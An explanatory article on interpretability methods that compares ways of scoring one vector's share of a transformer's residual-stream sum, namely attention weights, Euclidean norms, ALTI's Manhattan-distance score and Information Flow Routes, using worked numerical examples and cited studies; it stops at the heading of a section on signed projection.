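# How to score one vector's contribution to a sum in a transformer's residual stream

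## Vector sums in a transformer and the idea of a share

A transformer is the kind of neural network that today's language models use. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and changes these vectors layer by layer until it can use the last one to predict the next token. Each vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Most of the changes are additions, which makes a trained model easier to analyze. A layer computes a new vector at each position and adds it to the old one rather than replacing it.

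The vector at any point in the residual stream is a sum, and researchers want to know how much of it comes from each part. Because vectors have directions and can partly cancel one another, there is more than one way to express a part's contribution as a number. Researchers have used the part's length, its distance from the total, and its signed projection onto the total or onto an output direction. These scores can disagree about which token or component mattered most.

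### The residual stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at one token position the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that the model looks up in a table. Each layer then adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on one position alone. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks.

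The components of a transformer only add to the residual stream, so the only way to remove a vector is to add its negative. Elhage and colleagues report hints that trained models do this. Some feed-forward neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. Some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and pass it through a matrix with large negative eigenvalues, so the output partly reverses the input. The evidence is only suggestive, and the deletion may happen in some contexts but not others. Still, the parts of a stream being scored will probably include some that cancel.

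### How attention becomes a sum of vectors

An attention block has several heads that run in parallel. BERT-base, an older model used in much of the early work on this question, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. We consider one head and one position i.

To compute its attention weights, the head first derives a query vector from the stream at position i and a key vector from the stream at every position j that i can attend to. In a decoder model, which generates text from left to right, these are position i and the ones before it; in BERT they are all positions. The head divides the dot product of the query and each key by the square root of the key's dimension, then applies a softmax over the results to get a weight α_ij for each j. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.

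The head multiplies x_j, the stream at position j as the block receives it, by a learned matrix W_V to get the value vector of token j, which usually has only 64 or 128 numbers. It then multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and adds up the results. A second learned matrix, W_O, brings the sum back to the size of the stream.

Textbook accounts hide the sum over heads, because they string the results of all heads end to end and multiply the long vector by one large output matrix. Cut that matrix into one piece per head, and the product becomes a sum with one term for each head h. Matrix multiplication is linear, so W_O can also move inside the sum over tokens. The output of the attention block at position i is then

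o_i = Σ_h Σ_j α_ij^h x_j W_V^h W_O^h

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) rewrites attention in this way to analyse BERT. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) uses the same form for decoder models such as LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each summand is the vector that source token j adds to position i through head h. The Wikipedia passages that Kobayashi and colleagues fed to BERT averaged 122 tokens, so with 12 heads, a single position in a single layer has 1,464 summands on average.

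The formula also shows why the attention weight cannot itself be the share, although many studies have treated it that way. The weight multiplies a vector, and even a large weight adds almost nothing to the sum if the vector is very short. Kobayashi and colleagues give the example of the separator token that BERT places between passages. Earlier analysts had found that this token receives remarkably large weights, but that changing those weights does not change BERT's predictions of masked words. The weight is also never negative and carries no information about direction.

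Two further kinds of vector complete the sum. One is the residual vector r_i, the stream as it was before the block, to which the block adds its output. The other is the biases, constant vectors that older models add at several points. Written out, the stream after the attention block is

y_i = r_i + Σ_h Σ_j α_ij^h x_j W_V^h W_O^h + biases

Layer normalisation keeps vectors at a steady scale. It subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues showed in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) that if the standard deviation is held at its value from the actual run, everything except adding the bias acts linearly on each summand separately.

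Analysts must choose how to count the biases. Suppose a head adds a bias b_V to every value vector. Because the head's attention weights sum to 1, the bias always adds the same vector, b_V W_O, to the output. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) leave it inside the tokens' vectors, so each source token gets a part of the constant in proportion to its weight. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, collect every bias in the model into a separate term. Both conventions give the same total but divide it differently, so two analysts can assign different vectors to the same token before either has picked a score. Many newer models avoid this problem. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that Llama, PaLM and OLMo have no biases in their attention matrices.

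### How far the sum can be trusted

The decomposition is arithmetically exact. Mickus and colleagues split BERT embeddings into four terms (input, attention, feed-forward and biases) and found that the terms added up to the real embeddings to within one part in ten million in absolute value.

The decomposition describes one finished run. It treats the attention weights and normalisation scales as fixed numbers, although the model computed them from the same vectors that the analyst is separating. Mickus and colleagues note that the terms are not independent, since the scale depends on the size of earlier vectors. Removing one summand and letting the model run on will also change later weights and scales. Only an experiment can show whether a vector's share of the sum predicts the effect of removing it.

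The label "source token" can also be misleading. Above the first layer, x_j is the stream at position j, which by then contains material from other positions, as Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) stress in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. The output of the feed-forward blocks can't be split by source token at all, because the blocks compute it with a non-linear function, even though it enters the stream as an ordinary summand. When Mickus and colleagues fitted a linear map to BERT's feed-forward blocks on almost 900,000 tokens, 30 to 60 per cent of the variance remained unexplained.

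Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, doubt that an exact decomposition is automatically meaningful. They decomposed the vectors of machine-translation models and described each term by its relative length and its cosine with the total. These measures tracked translation quality fairly well across a whole corpus but less well for single sentences. Models trained for the same translation task from different random starting points could also differ more than models trained for different tasks. The finding concerns only translation models and two measures, so it does not rule out the approach, but it does make it risky to apply one trained model's ranking to another.

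### One number for each vector

The general problem is to assign each vector z_j in a sum y = z_1 + ... + z_m one number that expresses its share of y.

If the summands were positive numbers, division would settle the matter. With vectors, every coordinate has its own answer. Take three summands with two coordinates each:

z_1 = (6, 1), z_2 = (−5, 1), z_3 = (2, 2), with total y = (3, 4).

In the first coordinate, z_1 contributes 6, twice the total of 3. In the second, it contributes 1 out of 4. The −5 from z_2 cancels most of that 6, so the two vectors add up to (1, 2), which is much smaller than either of them. This cancellation makes the importance of z_1 unclear. By its own size, z_1 is the largest contributor, but it matters much less when judged by what remains after z_2 is added. Yet removing only z_1 would change the total to (−3, 3), which points in a very different direction.

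### Which total?

A share is always a share of something, and the literature uses at least four totals.

| Total | Its summands |
|---|---|
| One head's output | one vector per source token |
| The attention block's output | one vector per source token and head, plus any biases |
| The stream after the residual is added | all of the above, plus the residual vector |
| An output logit | one number for every head and feed-forward block in every layer, plus one for the embedding |

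The total in the last row is a single number, a token's logit, which is its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. After the final layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of the stream with that token's column. Because the stream is a sum, the logit is also a sum, and each component contributes the dot product of its own vector with the column. Ferrando and colleagues write out this sum in their 2024 primer.

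A summand's share can change greatly when it is measured against a different total. Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1 however little the head adds to the stream, so a token can dominate the output of a head that hardly matters. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore define two versions of their score, one relative to the head's own output and one relative to the combined output of all heads. In the example, suppose one head produces z_1 and z_3, and a second head produces only z_2. Then z_2 is its head's entire output, but its large first coordinate opposes the block's total output. Adding the residual vector changes the total again.

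### Four properties to test a score against

Mickus and colleagues wanted an importance score to depend on whether a term points the same way as the total and on how large the term is relative to the total. Both requirements are reasonable, but a more specific one helps to tell the competing scores apart.

Only some scores can be negative. The −5 in z_2 has the opposite sign to the 3 in the total, and a score that is never negative cannot show this. It must give z_2 either a positive share or a share of zero.

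Another property is whether the scores add up to the whole, which is 1 for shares and the logit for parts of a logit. Dividing any list of positive numbers by their sum makes them add up to 1, so this property is informative only if it holds without that step.

Merging matters because the analyst chooses how finely to divide the sum. In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues added up everything a source token sends through all the heads, then scored the total. Cunningham and Muça Cirone score each head's vector separately. If z_1 and z_2 come from the same token through two heads, the first procedure scores only their sum, (1, 2). If the score respects merging, the score of (1, 2) equals the score of z_1 plus the score of z_2. Otherwise, a token's rank can depend on how finely the analyst divides the sum.

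The remaining property is stability when the total is small. If z_3 were (−1, −2), the total would be zero and a share of it would be meaningless. Totals near zero also cause trouble. With z_3 = (−1, −1.9) the total is (0, 0.1), and with z_3 = (−1, −2.1) it is (0, −0.1). A change of 0.2 in one coordinate reverses the total's direction, and any score that compares directions with the total reverses too. Such totals are plausible, since earlier work that Cunningham and Muça Cirone review describes heads whose output shrinks towards zero when they place most of their weight on a token with little content.

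No score that assigns 1 to the whole can have every property on this list. Suppose the total is (0, 0.1), which must score 1. A summand (0, 1) is ten times that total, so merging requires it to score 10, and the remaining summands must score −9 between them. These scores grow larger in magnitude as the total shrinks. A score that stays moderate here cannot satisfy both merging and the fixed sum of 1.

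## Scoring a summand by its Euclidean norm

The simplest way to turn a vector into a number is to take its Euclidean length, or norm: the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed this in 2020 as a replacement for the raw attention weight. Write f(x_j) for the vector that token j would send through a head at full weight, bias included, so that the summand is α_ij f(x_j). Its length is

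‖α_ij f(x_j)‖ = α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

because the weight is never negative. The new score is the old attention weight times the length of the vector it multiplies. Dividing each length by the sum of all the lengths turns it into a share, the norm score.

### What the length adds to the attention weight

The correction matters because the vectors f(x_j) differ in length. In BERT-base, the standard deviation of these lengths within a head averaged 22 per cent of their mean, and in the most variable head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. The lengths also vary systematically, with short vectors for common words as well as for the heavily attended separator token. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75. The correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06, so an analyst looking only at the weights would have missed the pattern.

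Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the score on a task with known answers. They trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to guess which German word corresponds to each English one. In the best layer, using norms instead of attention weights cut the error rate from 29.8 to 25.0 per cent. Two dedicated word-alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 per cent.

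These figures are for matching German words to the English word the decoder had just read, where heads with larger average norms tended to make fewer errors. When the researchers matched German words to the English word the decoder was about to produce, norms still did better than weights, but heads with larger norms made more errors. The researchers did not explain the reversal. It suggests some caution about treating a large norm as a sign of importance, because a head can write a large vector that has little to do with the analyst's question.

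### Why the lengths do not add up to the total

In the running example, z_1 = (6, 1), z_2 = (−5, 1) and z_3 = (2, 2) have lengths 6.08, 5.10 and 2.83. The lengths add up to 14.01, so the norm scores are about 43, 36 and 20 per cent. z_1 and z_2 score highest even though they largely cancel each other.

The norm measures how much a summand adds to the stream, regardless of what happens to it afterwards. Deleting one summand while holding the others fixed moves the total by a distance exactly equal to that summand's norm. Deleting z_1, for instance, moves it by 6.08. The norm doesn't measure the direction of that move. Deleting z_2, the second-largest summand, moves the total to (8, 3) and increases its length from 5 to 8.54.

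The gap between 14.01 and 5 comes from the triangle inequality. Two vectors laid end to end form two sides of a triangle, and their sum is the third side, so

‖a + b‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + ‖b‖

For nonzero vectors the two sides of the formula are equal only if a and b point the same way. With more summands, the exact relation is

‖y‖² = Σ_j ‖z_j‖² + 2 Σ_{j<k} z_j · z_k

In the example, the squared lengths are 37, 26 and 8, which add up to 71. The dot products between pairs are −29, 14 and −8. Twice their sum is −46, and 71 − 46 = 25, the squared length of the total. The lengths of the vectors determine the sum of squares but do not determine the dot products, which account for all the reinforcement and cancellation.

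Such a gap can also arise without cancellation. If a hundred vectors of length 1 are mutually perpendicular, their lengths add up to 100 but their sum has length 10, even though none of them opposes any other. Something similar may be common in practice. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the cosines between the vectors from source tokens and the attention output centre near zero, with a mean of about 0.012.

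*One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, uses the triangle inequality to show that a single attention head's output can be no longer than the attention-weighted sum of the value vectors' lengths. A head that puts nearly all its weight on very short vectors must therefore produce a short output. But a short output doesn't imply that the value vectors were short, because long vectors can cancel.

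### Adding first or measuring first

The length of a sum of vectors generally differs from the sum of their lengths, so it matters whether an analyst adds before or after measuring length. Kobayashi and colleagues did both in 2020. To align words using a whole layer, they added the vectors a source token sends through the layer's heads and measured the length of the result. To find the layer with the largest norms, they averaged the lengths in each head and added the averages.

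*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) scores an entire attention head by the length of its output at each position, averaged over a text. That output is a sum over source tokens, so the score leaves out anything that cancelled among them. The paper measures the vector before the output matrix W_O, which can stretch or shrink it, so two heads with equal scores may add vectors of quite different lengths to the residual stream.

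The best-known result to depend on this choice is the context-mixing ratio, which Kobayashi and colleagues introduced in 2021 when they extended the norm score to the residual connection and layer normalisation. They normalise each summand separately, leave out the constant bias at the end and form two groups. One vector, c_i, is the sum of everything that comes from other tokens. The other, s_i, is what position i keeps of itself: its residual vector plus whatever it sends itself through attention. The ratio is

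r_i = ‖c_i‖ / (‖c_i‖ + ‖s_i‖)

Suppose z_1 and z_2 come from context and z_3 comes from the token itself. The context vectors add up to (1, 2), which has length 2.24, and z_3 has length 2.83, so the ratio is 2.24 / (2.24 + 2.83) = 0.44. If the analyst measures z_1 and z_2 separately, the ratio is (6.08 + 5.10) / (6.08 + 5.10 + 2.83) = 0.80. The position therefore appears to mostly preserve itself or mostly absorb context, depending on whether the analyst adds the context vectors before measuring them. By the triangle inequality, measuring them separately can never give the lower ratio.

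Before 2021, a common way to include the residual connection was to assume that it mattered exactly as much as attention, a method due to Abnar and Zuidema. This caps the ratio at 50 per cent. Kobayashi and colleagues measured it instead, and got these averages on Wikipedia text:

| What the analysis counts | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Norms, attention alone | 85.2% | 84.4% |
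| Attention weights, residual assumed equal | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Norms, attention and residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Norms, attention, residual and layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Individual values vary widely around these averages, from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent in BERT-base. Masked words, which the model has to infer from context, reach averages of 19 to 30 per cent in the middle and later layers. The mean also varies with model size and is 37 per cent in BERT-tiny and 15 per cent in BERT-large. These are all masked language models from 2018 and 2019 or closely related models, so the numbers shouldn't be assumed to apply to current decoder models.

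Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons on the attention side for the low ratio. The learned matrices shrink their input, by a rough estimate to 0.88 of its length in BERT-base, and the heads then give much of their weight to short vectors. A vector shrunk to 0.88 beside an unshrunk residual would still give a ratio of 0.88 / 1.88, or 47 per cent, so most of the drop to 22 per cent must come from elsewhere. Short vectors are one possible cause. Another is that averaging vectors that point in different directions shortens the result. Because the ratio uses the length of the summed vector, it cannot distinguish context that was never written from context that was written and then cancelled.

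### Feed-forward blocks and a second meaning of "cancel"

The 2021 analysis stopped at the attention block. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) extended the norm score to the feed-forward block in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps*. The output of the block's non-linear function has no natural split by source token, so they used integrated gradients to divide it. This method raises all the tokens' inputs to the function together from zero to their actual values, and credits each token with the change in output that its own input causes along the way. The credits add up exactly to the function's output. Other methods, such as the Shapley value from game theory, also give exact splits, so this division is a choice, unlike the division of attention by source token.

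They used this to compute the norm of every source token's contribution to every position, before and after each component. They measured the change between two such maps of norms as 1 minus their rank correlation. The feed-forward network changed the map by 0.21 on average in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. But the residual addition and the next layer normalisation tended to move the map back towards what it had been before the feed-forward network. They describe this as the components cancelling out each other's effects, and report similar results for several other masked models and for OPT, a small decoder model.

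They trace the effect to two causes. First, the residual vector is more than twice as long as the feed-forward output it joins in most layers. Second, feed-forward outputs have very large values in a few coordinates, and the layer normalisation's learned gains tend to be small in those coordinates. When the researchers left out the 1 per cent of coordinates with the lowest gains, the change made by the feed-forward network fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

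Neither cause requires any two vectors to oppose each other. A long residual vector can keep the ranking of lengths nearly unchanged even if the feed-forward output is perpendicular to it, and then all of that output remains in the sum. A small gain scales a coordinate down without adding anything of the opposite sign. So the study is good evidence that later steps undo changes in the norm map, but it doesn't show cancellation in the sense of z_1 and z_2, because lengths alone can't show that.

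### What lengths are good for and what they miss

Norms still have several advantages. Computing them for attention takes one forward pass and no gradients. They are never negative, so dividing each by their sum gives nonnegative shares that add up to 1. Rotating the whole space doesn't change them, so they don't depend on the model's choice of axes. In removal tests by Cunningham and Muça Cirone, multiplying attention weights by vector lengths improved on the weights alone, although adding direction helped more.

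Norm scores also stay stable when the total is close to zero. When z_3 changes from (−1, −1.9) to (−1, −2.1), the total reverses, but the norm scores barely change, from 46, 38 and 16 per cent to 45, 38 and 17. They are stable because the calculation doesn't use the total, which is also the main objection to them.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the length of the vector each layer of Llama 3.1 70B adds to the residual stream, relative to the length of the stream itself, on ten grade-school maths problems. This relative length is high in the first half of the network, drops sharply around the middle, and rises again in the last few layers. Judged by length alone, the first half seems to contribute most. The researchers then computed the cosine between each layer's output and the stream it is added to. The cosines are mostly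 positive in the early layers but tend to be negative in the rest of the first half, which the researchers interpret as erasing what is already in the stream. Around the middle the sign flips, and later layers mostly strengthen what is there. If a layer erases one thing and writes something new in a perpendicular direction, the cosine shows only the erasure. Still, the norm doesn't distinguish erasing from strengthening, and here that distinction changes how we interpret the first half of the network.

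Ferrando and colleagues raised the problem of direction in 2022, using BERT-type models. The summands that make up an attention block's outputs vary much more in direction than the outputs themselves, which all point in similar directions. The summands are especially scattered in the first layers, where they are spread almost evenly around the space. The similarity of the outputs therefore doesn't justify ignoring the directions of the summands.

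Their other complaint is that the Euclidean norm squares each coordinate, which gives extra weight to a few unusually large ones. In a vector with 99 coordinates of 1 and one of 10, the large coordinate contributes 100 of the 199 units of squared length, just over half. If the analyst adds up absolute values instead, it contributes 10 of 109, about 9 per cent. This worry seems well founded, since 1 per cent of the coordinates accounted for so much of the change measured in the later feed-forward study. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that the feed-forward network uses those coordinates to signal a change of context. But the squaring may equally have made a few large numbers look more important than they were, and the norm map alone cannot show which explanation is right.

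## Scoring a summand by its Manhattan distance to the sum

The norm score ignores direction and squares every coordinate. In 2022, Ferrando and colleagues tried to fix both problems with ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), which gives a summand a higher score the closer it is to the total. ALTI uses the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates.

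### The formula, step by step

ALTI's total y is the residual stream at position i after the attention block, the residual addition and the layer normalisation. The summand z_j is source token j's entire contribution to y, with the attention weights applied and the vectors from all heads summed before scoring. The summand for position i itself also includes the residual vector. Biases are part of y but are not included in any token's summand.

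Write ‖v‖₁ for the Manhattan length of a vector, the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. The calculation starts with the distance from the summand to the total:

d_j = ‖y − z_j‖₁

Subtracting this distance from the length of the total turns it into a measure of closeness, the raw score:

p_j = ‖y‖₁ − d_j

Clipping then replaces negative raw scores by zero, and normalisation divides by the sum of what is left:

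c_j = max(0, p_j) / Σ_k max(0, p_k)

In the running example y is (3, 4), so its Manhattan length is 7.

| Summand | Distance to y | Raw score | After clipping | Distance score | Norm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_1 = (6, 1) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| z_2 = (−5, 1) | 11 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| z_3 = (2, 2) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The summand with the lowest norm score now ranks first, with four fifths of the total.

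ALTI computes these shares for every pair of positions in a layer and arranges them in a matrix. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers gives each input token's share of a vector in a later layer. Clipping is convenient here because the product of matrices with nonnegative entries and rows that sum to 1 also has nonnegative entries and rows that sum to 1.

### What the formula computes

The difference y − z_j is what remains of the total when z_j is removed, so the distance d_j is the Manhattan length of that remainder. The raw score is the amount by which removing z_j reduces the total's Manhattan length. For example, the vector 0.1y is far from y, but removing it leaves 0.9y, so its raw score is one tenth of the total's length, as it should be.

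Removing z_1 leaves (−3, 3), which has length 6, so the length falls by 1. Removing z_3 leaves (1, 2), and the length falls by 4. Removing z_2 leaves (8, 3), and the length rises from 7 to 11. Each calculation subtracts one vector and holds everything else fixed, without rerunning the model.

Manhattan length is a sum over coordinates, so the raw score is too. In one coordinate, let Y be the size of the total's entry. Let a be the summand's entry, counted as positive if it has the same sign as the total's entry and negative if it has the opposite sign. The coordinate adds Y − |Y − a| to the raw score, which works out as

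- a, if a is at most Y
- 2Y − a, if a is greater than Y

When an entry of the summand has the same sign as the matching entry of the sum, its magnitude adds to the score up to the magnitude of the sum's entry, and any excess is subtracted. When the signs are opposite or the sum's entry is zero, the summand's entry lowers the score by its full magnitude.

The first coordinate of z_1 is 6, but the total there is only 3. The first 3 units raise the score and the next 3 lower it, so this coordinate contributes zero even though 6 is the largest number in the example. The raw score of 1 comes entirely from the second coordinate.

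The same formula shows what the raw scores add up to. In each coordinate the signed entries of all the summands, with any bias included as one of them, add up to Y. The only departure from simple addition is the overshoot, the amount by which an entry exceeds Y, which the formula subtracts twice. Over all coordinates,

Σ_j p_j = ‖y‖₁ − 2 × (total overshoot)

In the example this is 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, which matches 1 − 4 + 4. When no summand overshoots, the raw scores add up to exactly the total's Manhattan length. A summand can overshoot in a coordinate only if another summand has the opposite sign there, so the scores fail to add up to that length when there is heavy cancellation.

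Very heavy cancellation makes the score unusable. When z_3 was (−1, −1.9), the total shrank to (0, 0.1), and the three raw scores were −6.8, −5.8 and −2.9. Clipping sets all of them to zero, so each share becomes zero divided by zero. This should rarely happen in ALTI, because its total includes the residual vector, which is usually long. It is more likely when an analyst applies the formula to the output of a single head, particularly if the head attends mostly to a sink token and writes very little.

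Unlike Euclidean length, Manhattan distance also depends on the choice of axes. For example, (4, 0) is the sum of (2, 2) and (2, −2). Each part's score gains 2 from the first coordinate and loses 2 from the second, so both raw scores are zero and the shares are again undefined. Rotating all three vectors by 45 degrees turns the total into (2.83, 2.83) and the parts into (0, 2.83) and (2.83, 0). Each part now gets exactly half, although the rotation changed no Euclidean lengths or angles.

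### How good are the two reasons?

Ferrando and colleagues argued for taking direction into account partly because they found, using the cosine, that the outputs are aligned while the summands are scattered. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, give grounds for caution about this measurement. They calculated how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine between random pairs of tokens in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. A few coordinates contributed most of it, and in two layers of XLNet a single coordinate contributed more than 99 per cent. They conclude that the apparent alignment of the outputs is an artefact of these few coordinates.

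If so, ALTI's first reason relies on a measure that its second reason gives us grounds to distrust, and the contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. But the basic case for considering direction doesn't depend on that contrast, because two summands such as z_1 and z_2 cancel whether or not a model's outputs share a common direction.

The same study gives good support for the second reason, about outlier coordinates. When Timkey and van Schijndel dropped one coordinate from BERT's eleventh layer, the new cosines explained only about 5 per cent of the variance in the old ones. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance. They also set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers of each model and measured the change in predicted word probabilities. The coordinates that dominated the cosine did not dominate the predictions in the same way, though the mismatch was milder in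 BERT's final layer. So a squared measure can give a coordinate far more weight than its effect on the model warrants.

A small example shows how much Manhattan distance helps. The total y = (1, 1, 1, 1, 20) is the sum of (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 20). With Manhattan distance, the raw scores are 4 and 20, so the first part gets 17 per cent. With Euclidean lengths and distances in the same formula, the raw scores are 0.1 and 18.1, so the first part gets 0.5 per cent.

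The norm score, which also squares coordinates, gives the first part 2 / 22, or 9 per cent. Most of the drop to 0.5 per cent therefore comes from combining squares with a distance to the total. The first part is perpendicular to the rest, so adding it increases the Euclidean length only from 20 to 20.1. A Euclidean leave-one-out score is close to zero for any summand that is perpendicular to the rest of the sum and much shorter than it, with or without an outlier. Once Ferrando and colleagues had decided to use distances, they had a reason to avoid squares besides the outliers they cite.

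Newer models still have outlier coordinates. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a handful of coordinates, in every model examined so far, that are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. If one coordinate among 4,096 is a thousand times the size of each of the others, it makes up 99.6 per cent of the squared length but only about 20 per cent of the Manhattan length. The extreme values are concentrated at a single token position, however, so an analysis of other positions may not include them.

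At the affected position, a large share for one summand may also be correct. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the massive activations to the output of a particular feed-forward block. That block wrote most of the vector's length, so its share should be large whichever distance is used.

Evidence from text similarity suggests that the advantage of Manhattan distance depends on the model. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested how well nineteen similarity measures reproduced reference judgements of how similar two texts are, using nineteen text encoders with up to seven billion parameters. In ten encoders, no single coordinate held more than 1 per cent of the variance, and the best alternative to the cosine improved on its rank correlation by only 0.001. In the other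 nine, which include GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, Manhattan distance improved on it by 0.028, while Euclidean distance did slightly worse than the cosine. Removing the ten dominant directions from those nine encoders eliminated 87 per cent of the best alternative's advantage, while removing ten random directions eliminated 10 per cent.

Comparing two texts is a different task from comparing a part with a whole, so these gains don't carry over directly, but the mechanism is the one Ferrando and colleagues had in mind. The results also suggest that Manhattan distance is a fairly mild remedy, since a measure that uses only the coordinates' rank order gained 0.053. In ALTI's removal tests, the Manhattan version beat a Euclidean version in almost every setting, with the smallest advantage on BERT.

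Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, extended the score to translation models, which have a separate encoder and decoder. They tested it on word alignment, the task Kobayashi and colleagues had used for norms. In the fifth layer of a German-to-English model, averaged over five training runs, the error rate was 47.7 per cent for attention weights, 41.4 for norms and 38.8 for the distance score. Adding the residual connection and layer normalisation to the norms gave 42.5 per cent. The distance score differs from the norm score in both direction and squaring, so this comparison doesn't show which difference accounts for the gain.

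### Opposition, overshoot and clipping

Cunningham and Muça Cirone object that distances cannot distinguish summands that reinforce the total from summands that oppose it. They also see no principled way to normalise distances so that they sum to something meaningful.

The first objection is too strong as a claim about the raw score. The distance from z_2 to y is greater than the length of y, so z_2 gets a raw score of −4, which correctly marks it as working against the total. The translation paper even describes larger distances as more negative influence, but it then applies the same clipping as ALTI. The clipping discards this information by giving z_2 the same score as a zero vector, even though removing z_2 would lengthen the total by more than half.

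The objection holds in one case. The vector 3y = (9, 12) points the same way as the total y, and −y = (−3, −4) points the opposite way. Taking away either one leaves a remainder twice as long as y, so both are at distance 14 from y and have a raw score of −7. A negative raw score can therefore mean opposition or overshoot, and the distance alone doesn't show which. If none of a summand's agreeing entries is larger than the total's entry in that coordinate, a negative raw score means that opposition outweighs agreement.

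The second objection is partly right. Without overshoot, the raw scores sum to the total's Manhattan length, which is a meaningful quantity, but with overshoot they sum to less. ALTI divides by the sum of the positive raw scores. In the running example this is 5, while the total has length 7 and all three raw scores sum to 1. A distance score of 0.80 for z_3 therefore means 80 per cent of the sum of the positive raw scores, not 80 per cent of the vector.

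The formula that Cunningham and Muça Cirone criticise is also not quite ALTI's. They write the distance as ‖o_i − v_j W_O‖₁, where v_j is the value vector of token j, and leave out the attention weight that ALTI includes in the summand. The difference can be large. Suppose the output is (3, 4) and a token with an attention weight of 0.01 has the projected value vector (3, 4). Its summand is (0.03, 0.04), and its raw score is 0.07. Without the weight, the score would be 7, the highest possible. The omission may be a slip of notation, but anyone who implements the formula as printed will compute a different score. Their removal tests don't include either form of the distance score, so they support the objection only by argument.

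### Scoring each head separately

In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) applied ALTI's scoring rule to GPT-2, OPT-125M and Llama 2. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the vectors at each position and whose edges are the summands. Starting from the final vector that produces a prediction, they work down through the layers and keep only edges that score above a threshold, between 0.01 and 0.04 in their examples. This takes one forward pass. The usual alternative, activation patching, replaces internal vectors one at a time and reruns the model to see what changes. Ferrando and Voita report that their method took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 examples, while an automated patching method took 8 minutes.

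ALTI and Information Flow Routes use the same rule but apply it to different summands. ALTI adds up what a token sends through all the heads, then scores the resulting vector. Information Flow Routes scores each head's vector separately, clips the score, and then adds the scores. It also scores the residual vector separately, whereas ALTI merges it with whatever the position sends to itself. Information Flow Routes therefore gives a score for each head, which ALTI does not, but a token's share then depends on how the vectors from different heads cancel.

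Suppose z_1 and z_2 come from one token through two heads, and z_3 comes from another token. ALTI adds the first two to get (1, 2), which has a raw score of 3. The first token's share is then 3/7 (0.43) and the second's is 4/7 (0.57). Under the 2024 rule, the first token gets 0.20 + 0 = 0.20 and the second gets 0.80.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose one token sends (2, 2) through one head and (−2, −2) through another, while a second token sends (3, 4). The first token's vectors cancel, so ALTI gives it zero. Scored separately, they have raw scores of 4 and −4, and the second token's vector has a raw score of 7. Clipping sets the −4 to zero, so the first token gets 4/11, or 36 per cent, of the total score.

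The threshold makes the division into heads matter even more. Ferrando and Voita drop individual head scores below it and renormalise the rest before adding them up for each token. A token that scored 0.009 through each of 32 heads would have a combined share of 0.29, but a threshold of 0.01 would remove it entirely. They report noticing no significant difference from dropping scores at this stage, so such cases may be rare in practice.

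In their results, feed-forward blocks generally score higher than single heads. They expect this, because a head is only a small part of an attention block, while the feed-forward block is scored whole. The difference in scores therefore partly reflects how finely the analyst divided each block.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) uses this scoring rule, under the name "normalized proximity", to measure contributions inside a language model.

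When there are only two summands, as in the feed-forward step of Information Flow Routes, the rule gives the block a positive score only if the block increases the stream's Manhattan length. The new stream y is the old stream r plus the block's output f, so subtracting f from y leaves r, and the raw score of f is ‖y‖₁ − ‖r‖₁. For example, if the block adds (−2, 2) to (5, 1), the result is (3, 3). The stream's direction changes a great deal, but its Manhattan length stays at 6, so the block scores zero.

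Ferrando and Voita report that the importance of feed-forward blocks in Llama 2 falls to zero in some layers when the model processes addition and subtraction. The blocks may have written almost nothing there, or they could just as well have erased or redirected part of the stream without lengthening it. Csordás and colleagues suspect that some layers in Llama 3.1 70B mostly erase parts of the stream, and a block that did this would probably score close to zero however much it removed.

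## Scoring a summand by its signed projection onto the sum

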